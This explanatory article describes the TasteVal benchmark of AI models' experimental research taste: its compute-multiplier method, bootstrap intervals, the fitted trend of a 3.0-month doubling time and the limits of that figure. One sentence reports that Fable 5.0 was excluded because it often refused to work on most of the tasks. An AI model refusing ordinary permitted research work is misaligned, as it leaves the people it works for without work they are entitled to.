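# The three-month doubling of AI research taste on the TasteVal benchmark

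## The claim and the terms it rests on

TasteVal is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models. It measures how well a model chooses experiments and learns from their results on AI research tasks, such as selecting the text to train a language model on. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research published it in October 2026. They report in *TasteVal* (2026) that the results of frontier models, those among the most capable when released, have doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. From 2023 until then, they doubled about every 14 months. The top model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, now scores above the best attempts by human experts at the same tasks.

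Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted the three-month figure on 12 October in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 476* (2026), and wrote that self-improving AI systems now looked more likely to become possible in 2027. Three days later, Patrika reported both the doubling and the forecast to general readers in a Hindi news story, *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट* (2026) (the title transliterates "recursive self-improvement").

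Jaffe and Sherburn had both worked on MLE-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an AI agent does machine-learning engineering from start to finish. They now class it with the tests that mix research judgment with coding skill, and TasteVal is their attempt to separate the two. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the work. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, who built a forecasting model at the AI Futures Project, supported the design. Their model uses an estimate of how fast AI research taste improves, and before TasteVal, forecasters relied on expert judgment for such estimates. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted a score in terms of computing, an unusual unit for a benchmark, so that forecasters could use it directly in their models.

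### Research taste and its parts

Suppose a plant scientist has one greenhouse bench and one season on a farm where tomato seedlings keep dying and the strawberry yield is falling. The scientist first has to choose which problem to study. If it's the seedlings, there are dozens of possible trials, since the cause could be the soil, the water, the light, a fungus or a bad batch of seed. A scientist with good taste might start by planting the suspect seed beside seed from a healthy batch, in the same soil, because either outcome would rule out several possible causes. One with poorer taste might try eight brands of compost in turn. The scientist then has to interpret the results. If the healthy batch did slightly better, the reason could be the seed, or it could be that its tray stood nearer the window.

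Potting, watering and counting also take skill, but a different kind. The equivalent in AI research is implementation, which means writing the code, debugging it and running the experiment. Research taste is the rest, which Jaffe and Sherburn divide into picking a problem, designing experiments and interpreting the results, as in the greenhouse example.

Other researchers define research taste differently. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) separates strategic taste, which it likens to picking a mountain, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to climb it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning et al., 2026) includes the choice of what to read. These differences matter when someone reports that a model's "research taste" has risen, because a model could improve a great deal in tactical taste and hardly at all in strategic taste.

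TasteVal gives a model a problem and asks it to propose experiments and draw conclusions. Jaffe and Sherburn call this part of research taste "experimental taste". The Researcher, which is the model or person being tested, describes each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Every Researcher works with the same Coder, so programming skill has little effect on how well a Researcher does.

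Jaffe and Sherburn keep the benchmark's eight tasks secret so that solutions cannot leak into the training data of later models, but they published one task they had left out. In the published task, the Researcher gets a pool of about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them as training data for a small language model. The score is the model's average error in predicting held-out text, with every language counting equally, even though the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

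In the published sample exchange, the Researcher starts with a baseline run that uses default settings, no filtering, and an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens for each language. To fill that share, the Coder has to use the Zulu text between four and five times. The run is unlikely to score well, but it gives later choices a point of comparison. The Researcher also asks for the error in each language separately, which would show whether the repeated Zulu text is a weak spot. TasteVal is meant to grade decisions like these about what to try first and what to ask for in the report.

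The Researcher never has to judge whether data selection in nine languages was worth studying. A greenhouse scientist who runs flawless trials on seedlings while problems with the strawberries ruin the farm has excellent experimental taste but has still wasted the season. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this gap and say that if models are improving more slowly at picking problems than at experimenting, the three-month figure overstates how fast research taste as a whole is growing. Evidence on picking problems has to come from other tests, such as the one in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), where models choose between pairs of research proposals.

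### Taste as a substitute for machine time

AI experiments run on expensive chips, and TasteVal measures chip use in GPU hours. One GPU hour is an hour of work by a single Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI training. Each attempt can use up to 40 GPU hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn treat experimental taste as a multiplier on computing, because a researcher who chooses experiments better needs less machine time to reach the same result. If each experiment takes two hours, a researcher who needs 20 experiments takes 40 hours, while one who chooses better and needs only ten takes 20. The first researcher would need a machine twice as fast to finish as early as the second. If the second researcher's advantage holds throughout, that researcher's 40 hours are worth 80 of the first's. Jaffe and Sherburn set the expert baseline, which is the best human attempt at each task, to 1. A model that reaches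 the same score as the baseline in half the GPU hours has a compute multiplier of 2.

This matters because machine time is scarce. AI agents now write much of the code in AI research, and the faster the coding goes, the sooner a laboratory reaches the limit on how many ideas its chips can test. Better judgment about which ideas to test is one of the few ways to make more progress with the same chips. People can disagree about how tight the limit is at the largest companies, since they could move chips from serving customers to research if they thought it worthwhile.

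Each TasteVal attempt uses one chip and runs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same hardware, not the same time on half the hardware. Ten chips let a researcher try ten ideas at once, but experiments run in parallel can't build on each other's results the way experiments run in sequence can. Large AI developers run many experiments in parallel, so the multiplier is at best an approximate guide to what better taste would save them.

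### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially. If M₀ is its value at the start and D is the doubling time, its value after a time t is

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/D)

With a doubling time of three months, a multiplier that starts at 1 stands at 2 after three months, at 4 after six and at 16 after a year. On ordinary graph paper this is a curve that hugs the floor and then shoots up, and it is hard to judge by eye whether such a curve is speeding up or merely carrying on. Taking logarithms to base 2 removes the difficulty:

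log₂ M(t) = log₂ M₀ + t/D

On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the values 1, 2, 4 and 16 become 0, 1, 2 and 4. A quantity that doubles every D months therefore appears as a straight line that rises one unit every D months. Equal distances on this scale represent equal ratios, so the step from 0.1 to 0.2 is as tall as the step from 1 to 2. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means the growth rate has changed.

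A reader can use the same relation to calculate a doubling time from two models. If one has a multiplier of 0.5 and another, released six months later, has a multiplier of 2, the multiplier has quadrupled, which is two doublings in six months, or one every three months. Jaffe and Sherburn plot the logarithm of each frontier model's multiplier against its release date, then fit one straight line to the period before December 2025 and another to the period after. The slope of the later line gives the doubling time of 3.0 months. The fit describes existing models, and extending the line beyond them needs separate justification.

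### What the 95% interval covers

The estimated doubling time of 3.0 months has a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well after allowing for chance. Chance could affect the estimate because TasteVal has only eight tasks, and each model normally attempts each task six times. A couple of unusual tasks could change the slope of the fitted line.

To estimate how much chance affects the doubling time, Jaffe and Sherburn used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing results. A computer picks eight tasks at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, so one task may appear three times and another not at all. It then picks runs within each of those tasks the same way, recalculates every model's multiplier, and refits the lines, including the date at which the growth rate changes. Repeating this a thousand times gives a thousand doubling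 times, and the interval is the range that contains about 950 of them.

Because growth is exponential, the range of doubling times implies a much wider range of growth. In a year, the multiplier grows about fivefold at 5.0 months per doubling, sixteenfold at 3.0 months, and about 130-fold at 1.7 months. A forecast that gives only the middle value omits this spread. The finding that growth sped up is better supported than the exact rate, because the interval for the earlier period, 6.6 to 54 months, lies entirely above the interval for the later one.

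Intervals for single models work the same way. Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.30, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37, entirely above the expert level of 1. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has a multiplier of 1.72, but its interval runs from 0.75 to 3.70, so its lead over the experts could be due to chance. Much of this uncertainty is common to all the models, because a draw with many tasks that suit AI raises all their multipliers and changes the slope of the trend line little. Jaffe and Sherburn are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's score.

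The interval is based on resampling the same eight tasks. If those tasks differ from the work of a leading AI laboratory in a way that affects the growth rate, the interval does not account for that error.

### What the short version leaves out

In the sentence Clark quotes, "experimental research taste" doubles, and in Patrika's wording, the experimental research ability of AI doubles every three months. The number measures computing efficiency, though a reader could easily think that models' ideas or discoveries become twice as good each quarter. Suppose the experts' best result on a task took 40 GPU hours, one model matches it in 20, and the next model matches it in 10. The second model has twice the multiplier of the first, even though both are measured at the same result.

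The multiplier also counts only the computing used to run experiments. A model can think before and between experiments without lowering its multiplier, as long as the whole attempt takes no more than 120 hours of wall-clock time. This makes sense if chips for experiments are the scarce resource, but it means that the multiplier doesn't measure a model's total cost.

Patrika also reported that Opus 5.5 had performed at the level of 24 human scientists. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, but they compare the model with the best attempt at each task and do not claim that it equals 24 people working together.

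Clark's summary of the results and Patrika's report both omit how good the models' final answers were. Measured by final score, regardless of the compute used, the models' performance has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration in December 2025. That is growth of about 1.8 times a year, whereas the compute multiplier would grow sixteenfold a year at its recent pace.

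## How runs become a compute multiplier

*TastyBench* had already described research taste as a "compute efficiency multiplier" in December 2025. TasteVal calculates that multiplier, starting from the record of a single run.

### From two runs to one ratio

Whenever an experiment produces a candidate solution, the Coder scores it on validation data and on separate test data. The Researcher sees the validation score and can use it to plan the next experiment. The test score is hidden from the Researcher and is used to judge the run. A run's test score, plotted against the GPU hours used so far, forms a curve that climbs in steps as experiments produce better solutions.

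Training and scoring both count towards the 40 GPU hours, but an experiment description uses none of them if an automatic monitor rejects it as too vague. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, points out that to compare what people and agents spend, we need to measure both in the same unit or convert them to one. GPU hours work as a shared unit because the experts and the models direct the same Coder on the same type of chip.

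To compare a model's run with the expert baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn find which of the two ended at the lower score. Call that final score s. Then

compute multiplier = (GPU hours the expert baseline needed to reach s) ÷ (GPU hours the model needed to reach s)

Suppose the expert keeps improving until the budget runs out at 40 GPU hours. The model reaches the expert's final score after 20 GPU hours and then improves further. The expert's run is weaker, so the comparison uses the expert's final score, and the multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

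Suppose a weak model makes its last improvement just as its 40 hours run out, and the expert passed the resulting score after 3 hours. The multiplier compares how long each took to reach the model's final score, so it is 3/40, or about 0.08. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 averages 0.07, which means the expert baseline needed a little under 3 hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

The weaker run's final score is the highest score that both runs reached. A comparison at any higher score would require guessing how many GPU-hours the weaker run would have needed to get there. A comparison at a much lower score would mainly reflect the early part of both runs.

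The multiplier could depend a good deal on the score chosen for the comparison, because a model that is twice as fast as an expert early on may not be twice as fast later. METR usually draws agents' curves as flattening sooner than people's, and thinks this is accurate for most tasks today. If so, an agent's multiplier shrinks as the chosen score rises.

Jaffe and Sherburn checked how much the compute budget affects TasteVal's results by cutting every run short and recalculating. For any cut-off from 10 GPU hours upwards, Opus 5.5 has a multiplier between 2.0 and 2.4, and Fable 5.1 has one between 1.6 and 2.0. The ranking of the models hardly changes. The doubling time gets longer as the budget shrinks, but from 10 hours upwards it stays inside the published 95% interval. Cutting runs short can't show what would happen after 40 hours, but the curves give no clear sign that the experts would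 regain the lead with a bigger budget.

### Averaging the ratios

A model normally has 48 ratios, from six runs on each of eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the runs within each task, then the geometric mean of the eight results. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.

Ordinary averages of ratios can give contradictory results. Suppose a model needs half as many GPU hours as the expert on one task and twice as many on another. Its multipliers are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. The expert's multipliers relative to the model are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so each appears to be 25% ahead of the other. The geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1 whichever one is the baseline.

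The geometric mean also limits the influence of a single unusual task. If a model has a multiplier of 1 on seven tasks and 16 on the eighth, the ordinary average is about 2.9 and the geometric mean about 1.4. This matters for TasteVal because one model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. A model with an overall multiplier of 2 can still be well behind the experts on an individual task.

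### Three references and the bridges between them

The expert baseline works well for models of roughly expert ability, but not for very weak ones. Suppose the expert's first solution came after one GPU hour and was already better than anything two weak models produced in 40 GPU hours. The method then uses the time of the expert's first solution, so both models get a multiplier of 1/40, or 0.025, even if one did far better than the other.

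At the other extreme, the multiplier doesn't measure how far a very strong model gets beyond the expert's best score. If two models both pass that score after 10 hours, both get a multiplier of 4, even if one then stalls and the other goes on to a much better result.

Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references: OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, the expert baseline, and Anthropic's Opus 5.0. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date. The expert baseline has no release date, so they assign it that of Opus 4.8, the model that serves as the Coder. When a reference has several runs at a task, its curve shows the fewest GPU hours any of those runs needed to reach each score.

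The next step converts a multiplier relative to GPT-4 into one relative to the experts. It uses bridging models, which are models that can be measured against both of two neighbouring references. The following example shows the conversion for a single task, with invented numbers.

Model A has a multiplier of 2.0 against GPT-4 and 0.10 against the experts. Dividing one by the other gives an estimate of how much more efficient the experts are than GPT-4:

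2.0 ÷ 0.10 = 20

Model B has multipliers of 2.7 and 0.06, which give a second estimate:

2.7 ÷ 0.06 = 45

The geometric mean of the two estimates is √(20 × 45) = 30, so on this task the experts count as 30 times as efficient as GPT-4. An early model with a multiplier of 0.6 against GPT-4 therefore has a multiplier of 0.6 ÷ 30 = 0.02 against the experts.

The same steps work for models too strong for a useful direct comparison with the experts. If model C has a multiplier of 1.2 against the experts and 0.8 against Opus 5.0, then Opus 5.0 is 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 times as efficient as the experts. A new model twice as efficient as Opus 5.0 therefore has a multiplier of 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0 on the expert scale.

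A model qualifies as a bridge only if its multiplier, averaged over all the tasks, is between 0.05 and 3.0 against both references. Outside that window, Jaffe and Sherburn don't trust the reference to tell models apart. The window also means that no model can connect two neighbouring references if one is more than 60 times (3.0 ÷ 0.05) as efficient as the other. Anyone who extends the scale therefore has to add new references before the best models get too far ahead of the old ones.

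The method assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score. Each bridging model gives an estimate of that ratio at its own final score, so A and B in the example give estimates for GPT-4 and the experts at two different points on their curves. If the true ratio changes along the curves, averaging the estimates obscures the change. The two estimates in the example differ by more than a factor of two. In real data, a difference that large could arise by chance or because the ratio isn't constant.

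The ratio also differs between tasks, by up to ninefold, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimate it separately for each task. Using the average ratio for all eight tasks would give a model the same overall multiplier, because overestimates on some tasks and underestimates on others cancel in a geometric mean. But the figures for individual tasks would be wrong. The intervals would also be wrong, because the bootstrap draws some tasks several times and leaves others out.

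The recent doubling time depends little on how the models are chained. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated it with every model measured directly against the experts, with a chain that runs through every model, and with narrower and wider windows for the bridges. The median estimate stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every case. The standard method gives a bootstrap median of 2.7 months, slightly below the 3.0 months from fitting the actual results. Chaining matters more for placing individual models at the two ends of the scale.

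The published intervals don't account for chance in the references' own curves, because each round of the bootstrap re-estimates the bridge ratios but keeps those curves fixed. If the best expert on a task happened to hit on a good idea in the second hour, that luck would lower the models' multipliers on the task. Such luck would shift most models by a similar factor, so it affects claims that a model has overtaken the experts more than it affects the doubling time.

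### The performance multiplier

The performance multiplier uses only the final test score. It places that score on a scale where the naive baseline, a simple solution that a serious attempt should beat, is 0 and the expert baseline is 1:

performance multiplier = (model's score − naive score) ÷ (expert's score − naive score)

In the task of choosing training text in nine languages, the score is an average error, so lower is better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the naive solution has an error of 5.0, the expert's solution 4.0 and a model's 3.9. The model has improved on the naive solution by 1.1 and the expert by 1.0, so the performance multiplier is 1.1. A model with an error of 4.5 would have a multiplier of 0.5. The formula works whether high or low scores are better, because the minus signs cancel.

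If the model that reached 3.9 had passed the expert's 4.0 after 20 GPU hours, and the expert had needed all 40 to get there, the model's compute multiplier on that run would be 2. The two multipliers can grow at very different rates because a model can match the expert in half the GPU hours and then improve only slightly.

### What a multiplier of 2 is worth

A compute multiplier of 2 applies to experiments run one after another on a single chip. Choosing a good batch to run in parallel is a somewhat different skill, because it helps to try a variety of ideas. A model that gets twice as much as an expert out of a sequence might get more or less than twice as much out of a batch.

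Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel computing is probably growing faster than the one they measure. If so, the doubling time for a large laboratory would be shorter than three months. TasteVal has no parallel runs that could settle the question.

The multiplier also depends on which experts set the baseline. The baseline is the best of about three expert attempts per task, while a model's figure is an average over its runs. A multiplier of 1 therefore means that a model's typical run matches the best expert attempt, which is harder than matching a typical expert. If the experts had been twice as efficient on every task, every model's multiplier would be about half as large, but the doubling time would be about the same.

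A different Coder could change the figures too. One that made fewer mistakes would help every Researcher, especially those whose experiments are hard to implement. The tasks are also small and usually take less than ten minutes to score. A multiplier of 2 under these conditions doesn't mean that a company could hand its research to the model and get the results of a data centre twice the size.

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) proposes a different measure for comparisons that include salaries and the cost of running the model. It plots performance against total cost for people and for agents, and the measure is the budget at which the two curves cross and people become the better value. METR illustrated this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

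Jaffe and Sherburn plotted four of their tasks this way and found no crossing point, because Opus 5.5 did better than the human experts for less money throughout the range they observed. The average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5, including the chip, and $9,123 for an expert. Measuring only GPU hours leaves out this difference in cost, which is much larger than the difference in computing.

### Why not a time horizon or an ability score

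The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress, explains the calculation. Testers first time people on a large set of tasks. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to each model's successes and failures:

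p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance is one half. A model that nearly always completes ten-minute tasks, completes two-hour tasks half the time and almost never completes ten-hour tasks has a time horizon of two hours.

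Jaffe and Sherburn rejected this measure for TasteVal partly because it records whether a model completed a task, not how much computing it used. It also needs a pass mark, which would be arbitrary in the nine-language task because the error can always fall a little further. And the curve needs human times for tasks of many different lengths, whereas TasteVal's eight tasks all have the same budget. Hiring experts for such a range of tasks would have cost far more than finding one human reference point for each of the eight.

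They also considered item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams. It assigns every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and estimates both together from the full table of results. It works well for very weak and very strong models, but the ability scores are not measured in units of compute. In its standard form, the method also revises old scores whenever a new model is added, because the new results change the estimated difficulty of the tasks and therefore the ability estimates for all the other models.

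Jaffe and Sherburn wanted a scale on which a model's score doesn't change after publication, and they say that chaining provides one. It does as long as they also keep the set of bridging models fixed. If they added newly tested models to that set, the ratios between references would shift slightly, and so would every score that depends on those ratios.

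## The models and the fitted trend

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026 and fitted their trend to the 17 that were at the frontier when they came out. The table lists those 17 in order of release, on the scale where the expert baseline is 1. Most release dates come from Epoch AI's list of model releases. Those for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra come from Le Recul's French comparison, *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026).

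| Model | Company | Release date | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 13 June 2023 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 0.06 | 0.02–0.23 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 0.08 | 0.04–0.16 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 |
| Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 |
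| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 0.21 | 0.12–0.37 |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 April 2026 | 0.50 | 0.27–0.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 0.47 | 0.24–1.11 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28 May 2026 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 9 July 2026 | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 |
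| Opus 5.0 | Anthropic | 24 July 2026 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September 2026 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

The other three models are Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GLM 5.3, from its competitor Z.ai. Jaffe and Sherburn plot them but leave them out of the fit because they don't count them as frontier models. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 with a multiplier of 0.09, about the same as that of o3, which came out nine months earlier. Kimi K3 followed in July with 0.45. That is a doubling about every two and a half months, which suggests that the fast growth isn't limited to the fitted models. The evidence is weak, though, and part of the increase may be due to the 120-hour time limit, which four of Kimi K2.5's runs hit.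 GLM 5.3 has a multiplier of 0.59, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in the fit.

Jaffe and Sherburn left out some frontier models. They excluded Anthropic's Fable 5.0, released in June 2026, because it often refused to work on most of the tasks, and they tested nothing from Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, three weeks before GPT-5.2. Epoch AI scores the two almost equally, at 153.1 and 153.3, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of model ability. If Gemini 3 Pro also matched GPT-5.2 on TasteVal, the speed-up in the trend would have begun a little earlier than the fit implies.

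Six of the 17 models cover the 29 months before December 2025, and eleven cover the next nine months or so. Five of the first six are OpenAI's and six of the later eleven are Anthropic's, but this change in the mix of companies probably doesn't fully explain the apparent speed-up. Separate lines fitted to each company's later models, using the rounded multipliers in the table, have doubling times of about three months for Anthropic's six models and three and a half months for OpenAI's five. Anthropic's line is higher, by a factor of about 1.5 in June 2026, but both are far steeper than anything before December 2025.

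The two oldest models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also worked under simpler conditions than the rest because they couldn't use software tools reliably over a long run. Jaffe and Sherburn had them only read the task and the record of past experiments, then write the next description. Even so, the monitor that screens descriptions rejected about 16 of GPT-4's 85 proposals in an average run, compared with about one proposal every two runs for Opus 5.5. In preliminary tests, o1 and o3 did equally well under both arrangements, so the simpler one probably didn't distort the early trend much.

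### One line or two

A single straight line fitted to all 17 points on the logarithmic scale gives a doubling time of about six months. Its R-squared is 0.82, so it accounts for 82% of the variation in the logarithms of the multipliers. But the actual multipliers lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, as they would if growth had been slow at first and fast later. With separate lines for the earlier and later models, R-squared rises to 0.96.

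Some improvement was bound to happen. Two lines have four adjustable numbers, a starting level and a slope for each, and one line has only two. The Chow test, a standard check for a change in a trend, asks whether the improvement is larger than the extra freedom would explain:

F = [(E₁ − E₂) ÷ 2] ÷ [E₂ ÷ (n − 4)]

Here E₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, E₂ is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of models. The top of the fraction is the error removed by each of the two additional numbers. The bottom is the remaining error divided by the number of data points left over after fitting four numbers. Only the ratio of E₁ to E₂ matters, so the unexplained shares, 0.18 for one line and 0.04 for two, can replace them. With n = 17, this gives 0.07 ÷ 0.0031, or about 23. The unrounded data give 26.5.

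The test normally requires a date for the change, chosen in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn had none, so they calculated F at every model's release date that left at least three models on each side. They took the date with the largest value, which statisticians call sup-F. It was 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

Picking the largest F from a dozen dates makes a large value more likely by chance, so the usual tables for F don't apply. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore generated 3,000 artificial data sets with no change in the trend and ran the same scan on each. They made each set by randomly drawing from the single line's errors, with repeats allowed, and adding them back to the line. Fewer than one in a thousand sets produced an F as large as 26.5, so steady growth at one rate is a poor explanation of the data. The test is weaker evidence that growth changed abruptly, because multipliers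 that accelerated gradually would also depart from a single straight line.

The multiplier doubles every 14.0 months on the earlier line and every 3.0 months on the later one. Readers can check the second figure from the table. Opus 5.5's multiplier is 2.30 ÷ 0.28 = 8.2 times GPT-5.2's, which is just over three doublings (log₂ 8.2 = 3.04). Opus 5.5 came out in September, about nine months after GPT-5.2, so each doubling took between 2.9 and 3.2 months, depending on the day in September.

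The close agreement partly reflects the choice of models. GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5 both lie above the fitted line, by roughly 40% and 30%, so their deviations nearly cancel. From Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra, the multiplier rose from 0.40 to 1.60 in seven months, or one doubling every three and a half months. From GPT-5.4 to Opus 5.5, it doubled in less than two months. A fit to all eleven models is much less sensitive to such choices.

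The doubling time before December 2025 is far less certain, with an interval of 6.6 to 54 months. The multiplier doubled only about twice in that period, from 0.03 to 0.12, so a modest error in one or two models changes the estimate a lot. The interval for GPT-4 alone, 0.01 to 0.08, spans three doublings. The practical difference between the two periods is still large. If the earlier trend had continued, a frontier model in September 2026 would have had a multiplier of about 0.2. The later trend passes the expert level in early July 2026, and Opus 5.0, released later that month, was the first model in the table to score above it.

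### The step in December 2025

GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and has 2.3 times its multiplier. The two models come from different companies with separate development programmes, so the difference isn't evidence of a sudden leap. OpenAI's previous model in the fit, GPT-5, came out four months before GPT-5.2 and also had a multiplier of 0.12. OpenAI's improvement between those two models works out to one doubling every three and a half months, close to the later trend.

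Anthropic's step was larger. Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5 and raised the multiplier from 0.12 to 0.40, the largest rise in the table between successive models from one company. Part of that rise may come from the reasoning settings, since Opus 4.5 ran with a limited thinking budget and Opus 4.6 ran at maximum effort. The two companies' results date the speed-up to between August 2025 and February 2026, but not to a particular week in December.

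GPT-5.4 then scored lower than its predecessor (0.21 against 0.28), although it was three months newer and Epoch AI rates it higher on general capability (156.5 against 153.3). The gap may be chance, since bad results on a couple of tasks could produce it. It may also be real, because a company can improve a model's coding or mathematics without improving its choice of experiments. The doubling time is still about three months without GPT-5.4. The table's other ten later models give about 3.2 months, and the seven models that each set a new record, starting with GPT-5.2, give about 3.1.

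The later line's starting point matters more. The trend break fell on 11 December 2025 in only 48% of the 1,000 bootstrap draws, at GPT-5.4 (March 2026) in another 20%, and at Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5 in most of the rest.

A line that starts at GPT-5.4 is steeper because GPT-5.4 is one of the lowest points in the later period. Fitted to the table's values, that line gives a doubling time of about 2.2 months, compared with about 2.8 for a line that starts at Opus 4.5. This helps explain why the bootstrap's median, 2.7 months, is below the 3.0 from the actual results. With the break fixed at 11 December, the 95% interval is 2.3 to 4.8 months. Letting the break date vary widens it to the published 1.7 to 5.0, mostly at the fast end.

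Growth that picked up gradually over several months would also produce this spread of dates, and seventeen models are too few to distinguish a gradual bend from a sharp one. The difference matters for extending the line because, if the acceleration was gradual, the 3.0 months would be an average over a period when the doubling time was still getting shorter.

### Why the slope is firmer than the levels

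The interval for Opus 5.5 covers a nearly fourfold range. At one doubling every three months, that is almost six months of progress, and yet the trend is supposed to be measurable over only nine. The reason this is possible lies in how the slope of a fitted line is calculated. If yᵢ is the base-2 logarithm of model i's multiplier, tᵢ its release date and t̄ the average release date, then

slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

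If a bootstrap draw favours tasks that suit AI models and doubles every multiplier, each yᵢ rises by 1. The numerator of the slope formula changes by Σ(tᵢ − t̄), which is zero because the dates' deviations from their average cancel out. The line moves up by one unit and its slope stays the same.

Most of the uncertainty in the multipliers comes from the choice of tasks, and this uncertainty is largely shared across models. More runs on the same eight tasks would therefore narrow the intervals only slightly, while adding tasks could narrow them considerably.

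The cancellation fails where models have improved faster on some tasks than on others. A draw that includes a fast-improving task three times gives a steeper line than one that omits it. These differences are one reason the interval for the doubling time still runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

An error in the human baseline also cancels out if it is equally large at every score, but it changes the date when models overtook the experts. If the baseline were twice as strong, that date would be one doubling time later, in early October 2026 instead of early July, and Opus 5.5 would be only slightly ahead, at 1.15.

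The expert's error may vary with the score. A model's multiplier depends on how long the expert took to reach that model's score, which is low for a weak model and high for a strong one. The strongest human runs began by measuring how much the results of identical experiments vary, which uses GPU hours before it produces any improvement. A slow start like that raises the multipliers of weak models relative to strong ones, so growth looks a little slower than it was. An expert who started quickly and then stalled would have the opposite effect.

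### Changing the method

Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the fit under several changes to the method, with 1,000 bootstrap draws for each. The median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months throughout. Under every change except one, the largest F statistic passed the usual 5% threshold for a trend break in at least 91% of draws.

The exception was removing the two newest models, which left a break in 82% of draws and a median doubling time of 3.0 months. This test is important because points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope, and the newest models have the highest scores. Without them, the evidence for a speed-up is weaker, as expected with a shorter record, but the rate is about the same.

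Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the effect of making the two lines meet. Their standard fit estimates each line separately. By the table's figures, the earlier line reaches about 0.13 on 11 December 2025, and the later one starts at about 0.20, so the fit includes a sudden jump of about 50% as well as faster growth. When they required the lines to meet, the later one started lower and climbed more steeply, and the median doubling time fell to 2.5 months. This slightly faster rate is the better estimate if a sudden jump seems implausible.

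The doubling time is much the same when every model is measured directly against the experts. The fitted trend instead uses Opus 5.0 as the reference for the five models released from July 2026 onwards, and converts their results to the expert scale. If that conversion were too generous, it would raise the points that make the later line steep and could create a false trend.

Smaller compute budgets give somewhat longer doubling times, perhaps partly because they cut off the last hours of a run, which newer models use better. After the 30th GPU hour, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their test score, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

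### Models released since the paper

The three leading American developers have since released newer models. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has covered the releases of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. None of these models appears to have a public TasteVal score, and outsiders can't run the benchmark themselves because its eight tasks are secret.

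Scores on other tests are a poor substitute for TasteVal results. GPT-5.4 ranked above GPT-5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but did worse on TasteVal. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on that index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, but their ranking is not a reliable guide to their performance on TasteVal.

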